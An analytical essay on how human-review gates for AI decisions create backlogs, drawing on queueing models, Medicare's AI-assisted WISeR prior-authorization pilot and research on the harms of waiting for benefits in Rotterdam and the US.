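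*SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, concludes that nobody should set an escalation rule without a staffing model. It compares the expected wait for review with the time someone has to reverse the action before it becomes harder to undo. If the wait is longer, the operator must add reviewers, escalate fewer cases, or block or refuse the action by default. Refusing by default might be sensible when an AI agent tries to delete a database. In a benefits system, it would clear the queue by denying valid claims that would otherwise have been delayed.

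### Why a backlog outlasts its cause

Suppose the invented agency notices the problem after 60 days and restores the old threshold. The gate again escalates 95 cases a day, so the reviewers can clear only five of the 1,200 old files each day, which takes 240 working days, or most of a year. The files' combined time in the queue is about 36,000 working days while the backlog grows and 144,000 while it shrinks, so four-fifths of the waiting happens after the agency has corrected its mistake.

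To clear the backlog in 60 days instead, the agency would need to review 115 cases a day, 15 percent more than it can now. It could raise the number of escalated cases overnight by changing a setting, but it can't hire and train reviewers that quickly.

Driving tests in Great Britain show how long a backlog can last, though the delays had nothing to do with AI. The agency that runs the tests estimates that it lost 1.1 million in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) found that the average wait was still 22 weeks in September 2025, up from just over five in February 2020. In the three years to March 2025, the agency carried out 485,000 more tests than it would have at its pre-pandemic rate, less than half the number it had lost. It did not expect to meet its seven-week target until November 2027.

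The lost tests were only part of the cause. Between 2019–20 and 2024–25, the number of people passing the theory test, which learners must do first, rose by 43 percent. Until autumn 2023, the agency assumed it only had to clear an old backlog. Hiring was also slow. After 19 recruitment campaigns since February 2021, the agency had only 83 more examiners. In 2023–24 it asked 220 qualified staff to leave their usual jobs and conduct tests, which produced about 145,000 extra tests in six months but delayed other work, including tests for vocational drivers.

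US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) received 2.6 million applications and petitions in a single quarter and processed 1.7 million, according to the American Immigration Council's *New Dashboard Reveals Insights Into USCIS Backlogs and Processing Trends*. Clearing the backlog would have taken 9.4 months at the pace of late 2024, and 13.8 months by the third quarter of 2025. These estimates presumably assume no new applications.

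USCIS paused Streamline Case Processing, an automated system that handled cases without an officer's review, for additional vetting. New India Abroad's *Over 11 million immigration cases waiting at USCIS* links some of the immigration delays to this pause. This is rare evidence of waits growing after an agency became more cautious about automation, but the effect of the pause is hard to separate from that of the rise in applications.

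### When AI saves time and the queue still grows

An agency might hope to escape the problem by having AI speed up the reviewers' own work, for example by drafting the decision on each escalated case. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to work out when this helps. In their model, staff either do a task from scratch or check a draft from an AI system. Some errors get past the check and come back to the same team later as rework, such as a correction or a complaint. The staff time an AI-assisted task takes is

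$$T_A = r + MR,$$

where $r$ is the time spent checking, $M$ is 1 if an error slips through and 0 if not, and $R$ is the time it takes to put that error right.

In their main illustration, a task done by hand takes an hour on average and varies little ($c_s^2 = 0.10$). With AI, checking takes half an hour, but in 15 percent of cases an error slips through and adds two hours and 20 minutes on average. The mean falls to 51 minutes per task, but because most tasks are now short and a few are very long, $c_s^2$ rises to 1.25. If one task arrives every two hours on average, the mean wait rises from 33 minutes without AI to 42 minutes with it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the wait is shorter with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it is about five hours without AI and three with it, because a team that close to its limit gains far more from any cut in its average workload.

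The penalty in this illustration is small. At one task every two hours, the shorter handling time makes up for the longer wait, and a case takes about 93 minutes from arrival to completion either way. What Bartolucci and Vivo say about overloaded teams matters more for a public agency. They show that AI can stabilize such a team's queue only if two conditions hold. The first is that the AI route takes less staff time than doing the task by hand, counting rework:

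$$\tau_A = r + p(r)\,\mu_R < \tau_H.$$

Here $\tau_A$ and $\tau_H$ are the average times with and without AI, $p(r)$ is the chance that an error survives a check of length $r$, and $\mu_R$ is the average time to fix one. It is not enough for the system to write a draft in seconds. The second condition is that enough cases take the AI route. If $C$ is the staff time available per day, the share must exceed

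$$x_c = \frac{\lambda\tau_H - C}{\lambda(\tau_H - \tau_A)}.$$

Suppose the invented agency gets 120 escalated cases a day, each taking an hour by hand, and has 100 hours of reviewer time a day. If AI cuts the average to 51 minutes, using it on every case still leaves 102 hours of work, and the queue keeps growing. If AI cuts the average to 42 minutes, the queue stops growing once reviewers use it on more than 56 percent of cases.

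Both conditions follow mathematically from the model, but an agency can easily get the inputs wrong. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the AI route will seem to take less work than it does if someone outside the team has to do the rework. In a benefits program, that could be an appeals tribunal, or a claimant who spends weeks proving that the agency made a mistake.

Their other result concerns how carefully people check. A reviewer who wants to keep the total harm as low as possible should compare what a check prevents with the delay it causes everyone else in the queue. The best policy is then to check a draft only if its risk of error is above

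$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

where $\theta$ is the cost of taking up a unit of the reviewer's time, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking finds errors, and $K$ is the harm done by an error that slips through. In a crowded queue $\theta$ is high, so the reviewer lets more drafts through unread and spends less time on the rest. In one simulation, risky drafts became more common and the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 percent. A draft with a 50 percent chance of error then got only about a quarter of the checking time it would have had before.

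In this model, even a reviewer who is neither lazy nor biased toward the machine would check less under pressure. The formula for $\pi^*$ depends on an assumption about how fast checking reduces errors, and Bartolucci and Vivo call it plausible, but not automatic, that a busier queue always pushes the threshold up. If this effect holds in benefits offices, a stricter gate could lower the detection rate of the reviews it relies on. A law requiring a person to look at every escalated case would not prevent this, because an official could comply by looking for two minutes instead of ten.

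### How waiting creates more work

Bartolucci and Vivo keep the arrival rate fixed and acknowledge that this leaves out how people respond to delay. Some applicants call, apply again or send more documents, which creates more work. Others give up, which shortens the queue but leaves them without what they applied for.

A backlog can become permanent if it creates even a little extra work. Suppose that each day one in a hundred waiting applicants at the invented agency sends a query, which takes a reviewer half as long as a review. With 1,200 files waiting, the 12 daily queries take as much time as six reviews. The reviewers have time for only five extra reviews a day after the agency restores the old threshold, so the backlog keeps growing. With these figures, any backlog above 1,000 files grows because the queries take more time than the reviewers have to spare, while a smaller one shrinks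 without further action.

No public agency seems to have measured this whole loop for a limit on AI, but several have measured parts of it for ordinary delays. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, estimated that 72 percent of the calls it received in 2023–24 were "failure demand", up from 65 percent in 2018–19, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). The category includes calls caused by HMRC's delays and mistakes, but also calls caused by callers' own errors and calls from people checking on progress before their case was late. At least 13 percent of calls were about progress.

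Calls slow casework only if the same staff handle both, as some did at HMRC. In 2023 HMRC closed one of its helplines for three months, which freed 350 staff, and the National Audit Office found that cuts of this kind helped it work through its backlogs. But some of the callers it turned away could not get their problems solved online.

Calls to Britain's driver licensing agency surged when paper applications piled up during the pandemic. Between April 2020 and March 2022, 94 percent of these calls went unanswered, according to a parliamentary inquiry covered in Dunton (2023), *DVLA criticised for ‘antiquated’ operations and unclear modernisation strategy*. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of backlogs in driving licence applications* noted that unanswered calls outnumbered callers in June 2021 because some people had tried several times. In the United States,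 requests to the immigration ombudsman for help with a case rose by 79 percent in 2021, to 26,097. A summary by the law firm Fragomen attributes the rise to the backlog.

Clearing a backlog should therefore also relieve the phone lines, and figures from Australia are consistent with that. Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, cut its claims on hand from 1.35 million in early February 2024 to about 460,000 by July 21, according to the Department of Social Services' *Services Australia delivers 900,000 claims, reduces call wait times*. The average wait on its social security lines fell from a peak of about 33 minutes in February to about 25 in May, and the agency told parliament it had expected this. But it could also have put more people on the phones, so the timing alone does not prove that the smaller backlog reduced the number of calls.

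Waiting can also change when people ask for a service. Some British learners now book a driving test before their first lesson because they expect to be ready by the test date. The testing agency considers this a result of the long waits, not a cause. The pass rate was 49 percent in 2024–25, about average for the past decade, so early booking does not appear to have led to many more failed tests.

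The largest measured case is in Canada, where people use freedom-of-information law to find out what is happening to their immigration applications. Requests to the immigration department, IRCC, rose from 64,234 in 2017–18 to 184,587 in 2022–23, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *Access at issue* (2024). The Office found that 98.9 percent of the 2019–20 requests were for application files. The demand then spread to the border agency, which has access to the same files and whose requests more than doubled in three years. IRCC's *2024-2025 Annual Report on the Access to Information Act* counts 270,528 access and privacy requests, most of them about immigration files, and a staff of 96 to handle client records. The requests now have their own backlog, with 41,521 access requests outstanding at the end of the year.

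Delay explains only some of the access requests, since many people file them to learn why the department refused their application. Telling applicants the reasons upfront could reduce this extra work without hiring reviewers or changing a threshold. IRCC tried sending some refused applicants the officer's notes on the decision without waiting for a request, and access requests fell by 57 percent in the first group of visa applicants it studied.

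## Medicare's AI-assisted authorization pilot

Since January 2026, doctors in six US states have needed advance approval to be sure Medicare will pay for certain treatments. Private companies use AI to help review the requests, and a clinician must check every refusal. The program, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for chronic wounds. It is a rare public case in which an agency limited AI decisions and patients then waited for weeks, but the clinician check was only one of several things that changed at once.

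WISeR's biggest change was requiring doctors to get approval in advance. The pilot applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which had seldom required this. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1 percent of the program's spending on doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

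The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assigned one company to each of the six pilot states. WEDI (2025) lists them as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS says it wants requests approved automatically wherever possible, while any refusal must go to a clinician. The Michigan and Australian scandals are an argument for this kind of review, because it holds back only the decisions that hurt the applicant. If the AI system correctly finds that a request meets Medicare's rules, the patient should not have to wait for a clinician. But patients still wait while the companies screen their doctors' requests, however well the clinician review works.

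### From request to letter

A doctor's office can send its request directly to the company or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare's claims, which forwards it to the company. The company normally has three days to decide, but CMS warns that requests sent through the contractor may take longer. In Ohio, Innovaccer's online portal was still closed weeks after the program began, so offices had to use a slower route.

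The company first checks the paperwork. If the patient's Medicare number is wrong, for example, the company dismisses the request without considering the medical case, and the office has to submit a new one. Virtix Health's *WISeR in Practice* records users asking why they couldn't edit a dismissed request to fix a simple mistake. The company has since added a way to copy the old form, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*.

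A complete request then goes to medical review. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) shortens the time limit to two days if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery. Review can stall if the software fails or too few clinicians are available to check the refusals.

The office also needs a tracking number to put on its bill. The regional contractor's system can take 24 to 36 hours to create one, and one Ohio provider reported cases waiting more than a month and a half. Virtix sends its decisions before the number exists, and says CMS advised this to avoid delaying care. CMS told members of Congress that early reports showed decisions within about one to three days. In a letter, 31 House Democrats objected that this figure seemed to leave out the wait for the tracking number (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

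Finally, the company sends its decision to the doctor's office, with a copy to the patient. But in Washington, only the employee who had submitted a request could follow it in Virtix's portal, so colleagues could not see the decision there when that employee was away.

After a refusal, the office can resubmit the request as often as it likes, and each attempt has its own three-day limit. It can also ask to discuss the case with one of the company's clinicians. Providers told the House Democrats that they spent up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule such a conversation, which took place a week or more later. Virtix made offices resend all their documents each time they resubmitted a request, though it was testing a way to avoid this.

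An office can avoid the wait for approval by treating the patient first and billing afterwards. Medicare then holds the payment while the company asks for medical records. The office has 45 days to send them, and the company has three days to decide once it has them all. This moves the wait from the patient to the provider, but the provider may never get paid, which probably discourages many from trying it with an expensive implant. In Ohio, a claim may also fail because the office used a cover sheet that doesn't let Innovaccer match the records to the bill, according to CGS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*.

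CMS also planned to start exempting reliable providers from the authorization process in July 2026. Providers would qualify if they submitted at least ten requests in an assessment period and the company approved at least 90 percent of them. The exemption would last at least a year, with occasional checks on the providers' claims. Their patients would avoid the wait, but only after the providers had gone through the slow process to qualify.

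### What the released records show

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group critical of the program. The lawsuit's largest releases came in September and October 2026 and mostly concern the program's first few months.

The October release includes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson quotes several of these letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*. On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. On February 27, it told Zyter it had learned that the company had sent no decision letters to patients or providers in Arizona. After Innovaccer missed its January 5 portal deadline and an extension to February 5, CMS demanded a corrective plan and threatened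 to withhold payments. In March, it wrote to Virtix about blank or incomplete letters and patterns of refusals that it found questionable.

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined the program about a month after the others and was meeting its deadlines by February 28. It said its problems were technical and did not affect medical review. The release contains no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. In OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026), however, Virtix acknowledged procedural problems in the first months and called them a natural part of a pilot.

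The letters do not show how individual patients fared, including whether anyone lost necessary care. The figure of 459 cases means little without the number of requests Genzeon received. In some of the cases "awaiting a decision letter", Genzeon may have reached a decision but failed to send it.

Cohen (2026), writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, reports from the records released in September that companies missed the three-day limit on a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. On feedback forms from March, Ohio providers described patients crying in pain while they waited for an answer. These accounts are evidence that delay hurt some people, but they can't show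 how many, because dissatisfied providers are more likely to fill in such forms.

The most detailed figures on waiting come from Washington State. Cantwell, in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, reports that approvals at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days in April 2026. Before the program, they took three days for standard requests and one day for urgent ones. Almost 100 of the system's patients were waiting for steroid injections. The state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks.

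Cantwell, a Democratic senator, opposes the program, and her "before" figures are hard to interpret. Medicare did not generally require approval for these services before 2026, so it is unclear what took one or three days. Both numbers match the limits her report gives for WISeR, so they may be targets rather than measurements. The report also describes the four to eight weeks inconsistently, as the time to get approval in one place and the time to complete the procedure in another. The figure of 15 to 20 days is more useful because readers can compare it with the three-day limit without relying on the earlier figures.

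Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old Washington patient, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. Virtix refused the request on March 4, more than three weeks after the first application, and approved it on March 30, after more than seven weeks in total. In the meantime he could not drive or leave the house, and he canceled an anniversary cruise. He tried to pay for the injection himself, but the provider would not allow it during the appeal. He could walk again after the injection.

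CMS was still dealing with the problems in Washington after the launch. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) reported in September that CMS had required a corrective plan from Virtix for missing the three-day limit.

### The case for reviewing these services

CMS argues that the targeted services often waste money and can cause pain, bleeding, infection or other harm in patients who don't need them. The program excludes emergency care and services that would be very risky to delay, and CMS says it does not change what Medicare covers. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) cites a warning from the health department's inspector general that spending on skin substitutes, one of the targeted services, had risen by nearly 700 percent in two years. That growth is a good reason to check claims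 for skin substitutes, but it is less clear that it justifies making people wait for a steroid injection.

The program seems to have reduced the use of these services. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, steroid injections fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22 percent in the pilot states and by 4 percent elsewhere. Services that CMS had considered for the program but never included showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop.

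Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing procedures would have been wasteful, and some may only have been delayed. The effect faded between the first and second quarters, possibly because doctors had learned to fill in the forms, postponed procedures were going ahead, or both. A procedure delayed from March to May looks like a saving in the first quarter, but Medicare still pays for it and the patient spends two more months in pain.

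### Paying for refusals

The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims get paid for what the reviews cost them. The WISeR companies instead get a share of the spending they avert. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays

$$P = 0.25 \times B \times (1-d) \times q.$$

Here $B$ is what Medicare typically spends when it pays for that service in the area, $d$ is the share of such claims Medicare refused before the program, and $q$ is a quality factor of 1, 0.95 or 0.9. For a service that costs Medicare $1,000, with $d$ at 10 percent, a company earns $225 for a refusal if it has the top quality score and $202.50 if it has the lowest. It earns nothing for an approval, however quickly it decides.

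CMS points out that a company loses its payment for a refusal if the provider wins an appeal or gets a resubmitted request approved. The company also has to review resubmissions at its own expense. CMS audits the decisions and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes. These safeguards help, but a company still keeps its payment for a wrong refusal if the provider's office gives up after 90 minutes on the phone and no audit finds the mistake.

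The formula gives a company a reason to refuse requests but not to leave them undecided, because the company earns nothing from undecided requests either. It affects delay less directly. A company gains little by hiring more people to speed up approvals, because slowness alone can reduce its payments by at most 10 percent unless CMS takes further action. A wrong refusal can also add weeks to a patient's wait, as one did for Edgerly.

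### How much of the delay each cause explains

If WISeR worked as CMS intends, a patient would wait up to three days for a decision and perhaps another day and a half for the tracking number. At the University of Washington, where answers took 15 to 20 days, this intended delay would account for at most 30 percent of the wait. The rest occurred because the process didn't work as intended, though none of the wait would have happened without the new requirement.

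Failed technology is the best-documented cause of the delays. CMS's letters describe it in Ohio, and Zyter blamed it for the missing letters in Arizona. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, cautious review can't have caused the early delays in Ohio. Innovaccer may have started real reviews before providers complained in March, but an April status report still listed unfinished features. These sources don't show how many days the failures added to a typical patient's wait.

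The evidence on staffing is much weaker. Neither Cohen nor Hanson reports how many clinicians the companies employed or how busy they were. Virtix's refusals suggest that its clinicians had a lot to do, because it refused more than half of its requests and a clinician had to review each refusal. If Virtix had hired only enough clinicians to review a third of requests, they would have had at least 50 percent more work than they could handle, and the queue would have kept growing. Either a growing queue or a faulty portal could produce waits of 15 to 20 days.

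The payment formula probably explains little of the wait for a first answer. All six companies are paid under the same formula, but the released CMS letters went to only four of them, and those four had different problems. Patients elsewhere also faced delays. Tahir describes an Oklahoma rancher who drove two and a half hours for his usual injection, learned there that he now needed approval, and had to come back a month or so later. The formula may matter more for the time lost after a refusal, but measuring that would require CMS to publish how many refusals were wrong and how long providers took to get them reversed.

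The evidence doesn't support any estimate of how much time cautious review adds when a clinician checks what the AI system proposes. The clinician rule is also the same in all six states, so it cannot by itself explain why their problems differed, although it could have caused more harm where software refused more requests. The House Democrats asked CMS for the time from submission to decision and from decision to tracking number. Those figures would help, but they would not separate clinician review from the rest of the process. To do that, CMS would need to record when the AI system finished with a request and when a clinician opened it.

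### Congress and the program's future

Much of the political fight has been about whether CMS followed the right procedure. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice creating WISeR was a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's finding did not stop the program, but it let opponents seek a repeal under special procedures, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains.

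In July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up the repeal. House Republicans were less united. In June the Republican-led Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would ban federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare. Olsen (2026), in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, linked the move to lawmakers' concern about the program. According to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays, higher costs*, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Cantwell that excessive delays were unacceptable and that he would work with her office to fix them.

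The House bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the program running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, so opponents could try to add the ban to the next spending law. If they fail, they will have another chance after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the program.

CMS has said it may add more services and regions. A planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possibilities and states that some requests would be more urgent. A three-week wait for a back injection can leave a patient in severe pain, but the same wait for cancer treatment could affect whether the patient survives.

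## What waiting does to people who apply for benefits

Waiting for a benefit makes some people give up their claim, and it can keep others out of work for years after the money arrives. The best evidence comes from Rotterdam and from the US disability program, where researchers compared applicants who happened to get a slow official with those who got a fast one. The delays they studied came from ordinary casework, not from limits on AI. The other evidence on waiting concerns backlogs, a computer failure and the surge of claims during the pandemic.

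### Comparing fast and slow officials

In the US disability program, a simple comparison of people who waited a long time with people who did not makes long waits look less harmful than they are. Officials can often approve the sickest applicants quickly because their medical records leave little doubt, and those applicants are the least likely to work again.

Both studies get around this problem because the offices hand out cases more or less at random, and some officials are much slower than others. The researchers measure an official's speed from all of that official's other cases, leaving out the applicant in question. Applicants with slow and fast officials should have similar health and work histories on average, so if one group later works less, the wait is the likely reason. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2017), in *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, found that having an examiner who was a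 month slower on other cases made a successful US applicant wait about 0.6 months longer. It also reduced the chance of working three years later by 0.23 percentage points. The effect of a full month of waiting is therefore

$$\frac{0.23}{0.6} \approx 0.39 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A simple comparison of long and short waits in the same data gives only about half as much.

The method assumes that slow officials affect applicants only by being slow. If they were also stricter, for example, the effect of a refusal would look like an effect of waiting. Autor and colleagues found almost no correlation between examiners' speed and the share of claims they approved. In Rotterdam, the rules leave caseworkers little choice about whom to approve, and other staff help people look for work. The method also assumes that generally slow officials are not faster with certain kinds of applicant, which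 is hard to check fully.

### Welfare applicants in Rotterdam

*Deter and Deteriorate* (Vethaak, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,616 people aged 27 to 49 who applied for welfare in Rotterdam between 2013 and 2019. Dutch welfare is a last resort for people with little income and no substantial savings. Caseworkers have eight weeks to decide but can take longer if papers are missing. The average wait was nine weeks. Applicants with some of the fastest caseworkers waited about six weeks, and those with some of the slowest waited about 12.

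Having a caseworker who on average took a week longer reduced an applicant's chance of ending up on welfare by 0.62 percentage points, a large effect in a program where only 6 percent of applicants ended up without benefits. Vethaak and colleagues found that a caseworker's approval rate made no difference once they accounted for speed, so they think the extra applicants without benefits withdrew rather than being rejected.

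Among people who did get benefits, each extra week of waiting led to 0.44 more weeks on welfare and 0.36 fewer weeks of work over the next two years, with €222 less in earnings and €145 more in benefits. Vethaak and colleagues suggest several reasons. The city does not help applicants find work, or check that they are looking for it, until it has approved their claim. Some applicants may wrongly believe that taking a job would cost them their back pay. Worrying about money may also make it harder to look for work.

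But across all applicants, including those who gave up, slower caseworkers made almost no difference to work, earnings or time on welfare after two years. Vethaak and colleagues believe that two effects cancel out. Some people give up on welfare and support themselves by working, while those who stay in the queue end up working less.

Another explanation is that part of the measured loss among successful applicants reflects who gave up waiting. If applicants who were about to find a job anyway drop out when their caseworker is slow, those who remain will have worse prospects on average, even if waiting harmed nobody. Applicants who ended up without benefits earned an average of €13,037 in the first year, compared with €3,501 for those who got them. If the people who gave up would have earned €13,037 anyway, their absence alone would lower average earnings in the remaining group by about €84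 for each extra week of waiting, or two-thirds of the €123 loss that the study measured for that year.

This is a rough calculation. Successful applicants with slow and fast caseworkers had similar backgrounds, but so few people gave up that this similarity doesn't rule out a difference between the groups large enough to matter. The Rotterdam study is therefore stronger evidence that waiting makes people give up than that it makes them less likely to work.

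Rotterdam also made provisional payments. From the fifth week, a caseworker could pay 90 percent of the expected benefit to applicants who seemed likely to qualify. The city later deducted this money from their first regular payments. Some caseworkers did this more readily than others, so Vethaak and colleagues could estimate the effect of the payments the same way they estimated the effect of waiting. Among successful applicants, a provisional payment increased work by about 24 weeks over two years and earnings by about €10,500, which is roughly double what they would otherwise have earned. The payments had no clear effect on whether people gave up.

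An effect that large is surprising for an advance on money people were going to get anyway. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to more than €21,000. The first-year estimate, a gain of about €4,900, is a little more reliable. The payments probably did help people find work, but an agency should not count on them to double anyone's earnings. Nearly half of the applicants received an advance, so waiting in Rotterdam probably did less harm than the same wait would in a city that pays nothing until it has decided.

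### Disability applicants in the United States

Autor and colleagues studied about a million people who received a first decision on US disability insurance in 2005. The program is for people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work, so an applicant who earns more than about $1,000 a month while waiting risks being refused. Applicants who could do some work therefore have a strong reason not to work while they wait.

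Among people approved for benefits at the first decision, each extra month of waiting reduced the share working three years later by 0.39 percentage points, counting anyone who earned at least $1,000 in the year as working. Only 9.7 percent of them were working, so this is a drop of 4 percent. Their average earnings that year fell by $126, or 8.6 percent. Six years after the decision, each extra month of waiting still reduced the share working by 0.33 percentage points.

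These estimates avoid the main problem with the Rotterdam figures, because applicants with slow examiners were no less likely to end up with benefits. Autor and colleagues also tested their explanation using a program rule. The program pays nothing for the first five months of a disability, and substantial work during that time can disqualify applicants even after the agency has approved their claims. If waiting reduces later employment by keeping people out of work, an extra month should matter only after those five months. They found no clear effect of waiting during that period, but each month of waiting after it reduced later employment by 0.46 percentage points. If a gate held 1,000 valid claims for a month at that stage, about five fewer people would be working three years later, and nobody would be likely to trace this back to the gate.

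When Autor and colleagues included people whom the agency had refused at first, each month of waiting reduced employment three years later by 0.31 percentage points. The average applicant waited 13.5 months, counting appeals, so they calculate that the whole process reduced employment by 4.2 percentage points, or 19 percent. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, because most examiners differed in speed by weeks, not by a year, and it assumes that every month of waiting has the same effect. By the sixth year, the effect on the full group was too small to distinguish from zero.

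The damage was clearest among applicants who had earned more than average before they became disabled. They lost 0.45 points for each month they waited, while the estimate for lower earners was 0.19 points and could be due to chance. People who have worked steadily may have more to lose from a long absence.

Some of the loss may also come from worsening health. Prenovitz (2021), in *What happens when you wait?*, compared people who applied to the same program when waits were longer with those who applied when waits were shorter. Longer waits increased the number of health conditions that limited what applicants could do. This comparison is less reliable than one between examiners, because waits often lengthen in a recession, which can affect health in other ways.

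### When unemployment benefits arrive late

In one case, late payments seem to have helped people find work. In 2013, a faulty IT upgrade in California froze payments to about 211,000 people already receiving unemployment benefits. Flamang and Kancherla (2023), in *Temporary Shocks, Permanent Impacts*, compared people affected by the failure with similar people who were not. The average person affected had $825 held back and waited 34 days to receive all of it. Those affected found work 5.6 weeks sooner than the others, and five years later they earned about $500 more a quarter. Flamang and Kancherla argue that benefits allow people to stay unemployed for longer, which hurts their chances of finding a good job.

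This doesn't contradict the findings on disability insurance, since people on unemployment benefits can take a job without putting a pending claim at risk. It is harder to reconcile with the provisional payments in Rotterdam, where getting money sooner seems to have helped people find work. The Californians had lost a job more recently than many of the Rotterdam applicants, about a third of whom had been on welfare in the previous year, so a shortage of cash may have pushed the Californians into work that the Rotterdam applicants couldn't get. The California result is also remarkably large for a delay of $825. State records did not show whose payments were late because of the failure, and some differences between the two groups may have remained after matching.

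Even if the delay helped people find work, they still had to get through a month without the money. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, *The Impact of Government Transfer Payment Frequency on Consumption*, uses transaction records to follow low-income people whose unemployment benefits were late early in the pandemic. Over about five weeks of delay, they cut spending by 46 cents for every dollar of income they lost. They bought less clothing, put off home maintenance and paid less toward their debts. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found that spending fell by 20 percent among unemployed people who faced a substantial delay. Those who received benefits spent 10 percent more than before, probably because the federal government was adding $600 a week.

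In the Boston study, spending recovered fully once the back pay arrived, and much of the money went on vehicles and repairs. Back pay can cover a repair that someone put off while they waited, but it doesn't cancel the late fee on a debt they couldn't pay.

The evidence on eviction is less direct. Deshpande, Gross and Su (2019), in *Disability and Distress*, linked US disability records to records of bankruptcy, foreclosure and eviction. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, all three are more common among disability applicants than among other people, and disability benefits reduce financial distress, so shorter waits could help. This inference is reasonable, but it is based on the effect of getting benefits, not on a comparison of long and short waits. Causal evidence on hunger among people waiting for food aid is even harder to find.

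### Deaths and bankruptcies during the wait

The US Social Security Administration estimated that about 30,000 people died in fiscal year 2023 while waiting for a disability decision (Nextgov/FCW, *30,000 died in fiscal 2023 waiting for disability decisions from Social Security*, 2024). An average of more than 1.6 million people were waiting that year, so the death rate was a little under 2 percent. A first decision took almost eight months, a reconsideration another seven, and a hearing another year. The agency has since cut the number of pending claims from 1.27 million in June 2024 to 830,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026).

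An earlier audit, GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020), looked only at people who had appealed a refusal. It found that 109,725 of them, or 1.2 percent, died before the final decision on their appeal between fiscal years 2008 and 2019. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 people, or 1.3 percent, filed for bankruptcy while they waited. Waits were longest for claims from 2015, with half of these applicants waiting more than 839 days.

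These figures don't measure how many people died because they had to wait. Disability applicants are often seriously ill, and many would have died in the same months even with an immediate award. In Autor and colleagues' study, which left out people recorded as terminally ill, 16 percent of those who won benefits at the first decision died within three years, or more than 5 percent a year. They had waited less than four months on average. The people approved first tend to be the sickest, so their death rate isn't a fair benchmark for everyone in the queue, but it does show that many applicants die without a long wait.

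A longer wait also raises the number of people who die before a decision, even if it doesn't cause anyone to die sooner. Suppose that 1 percent of applicants die each year whatever the agency does. About five in every thousand will die waiting if decisions take six months, and about 20 will if decisions take two years. This may be part of the reason GAO found that people who applied in the years with the longest waits were more likely to die before a final decision. It can't explain why the annual death rate among people who appealed rose from 0.52 percent in 2011 to 0.72 percent in 2018, but a change in who was appealing might.

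The bankruptcy figures have the same weakness. Many applicants have already lost their earnings by the time they apply, so some would have gone bankrupt even if the agency had decided quickly. GAO cautions that the deaths and bankruptcies may have been unrelated to the claimed disability.

It is still quite possible that waiting kills some people. Applicants are waiting for health insurance as well as income, and some may go without treatment in the meantime. Researchers could check by comparing death rates among applicants who had slow examiners and those who had fast ones. Autor and colleagues had death records, but they assumed that the choice of examiner did not affect mortality and did not report testing that assumption. Without such a test, it is unclear how many of the 30,000 people whom the decision came too late to help would have been saved by an earlier one.

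### Does waiting screen out the people who need help least?

Economists, including Nichols and Zeckhauser in 1982, have long argued that a burden on applicants can direct help to those who need it most, because people who can manage without a benefit won't put up with much to get it. If waiting works this way, some of the people who give up can manage without the benefit.

Vethaak and colleagues think their results support this argument. Slow caseworkers deter more men than women, more people without a migration background than first-generation migrants, and more people who had not been on welfare in the previous year than people who had. In each pair, the first group generally has better job prospects.

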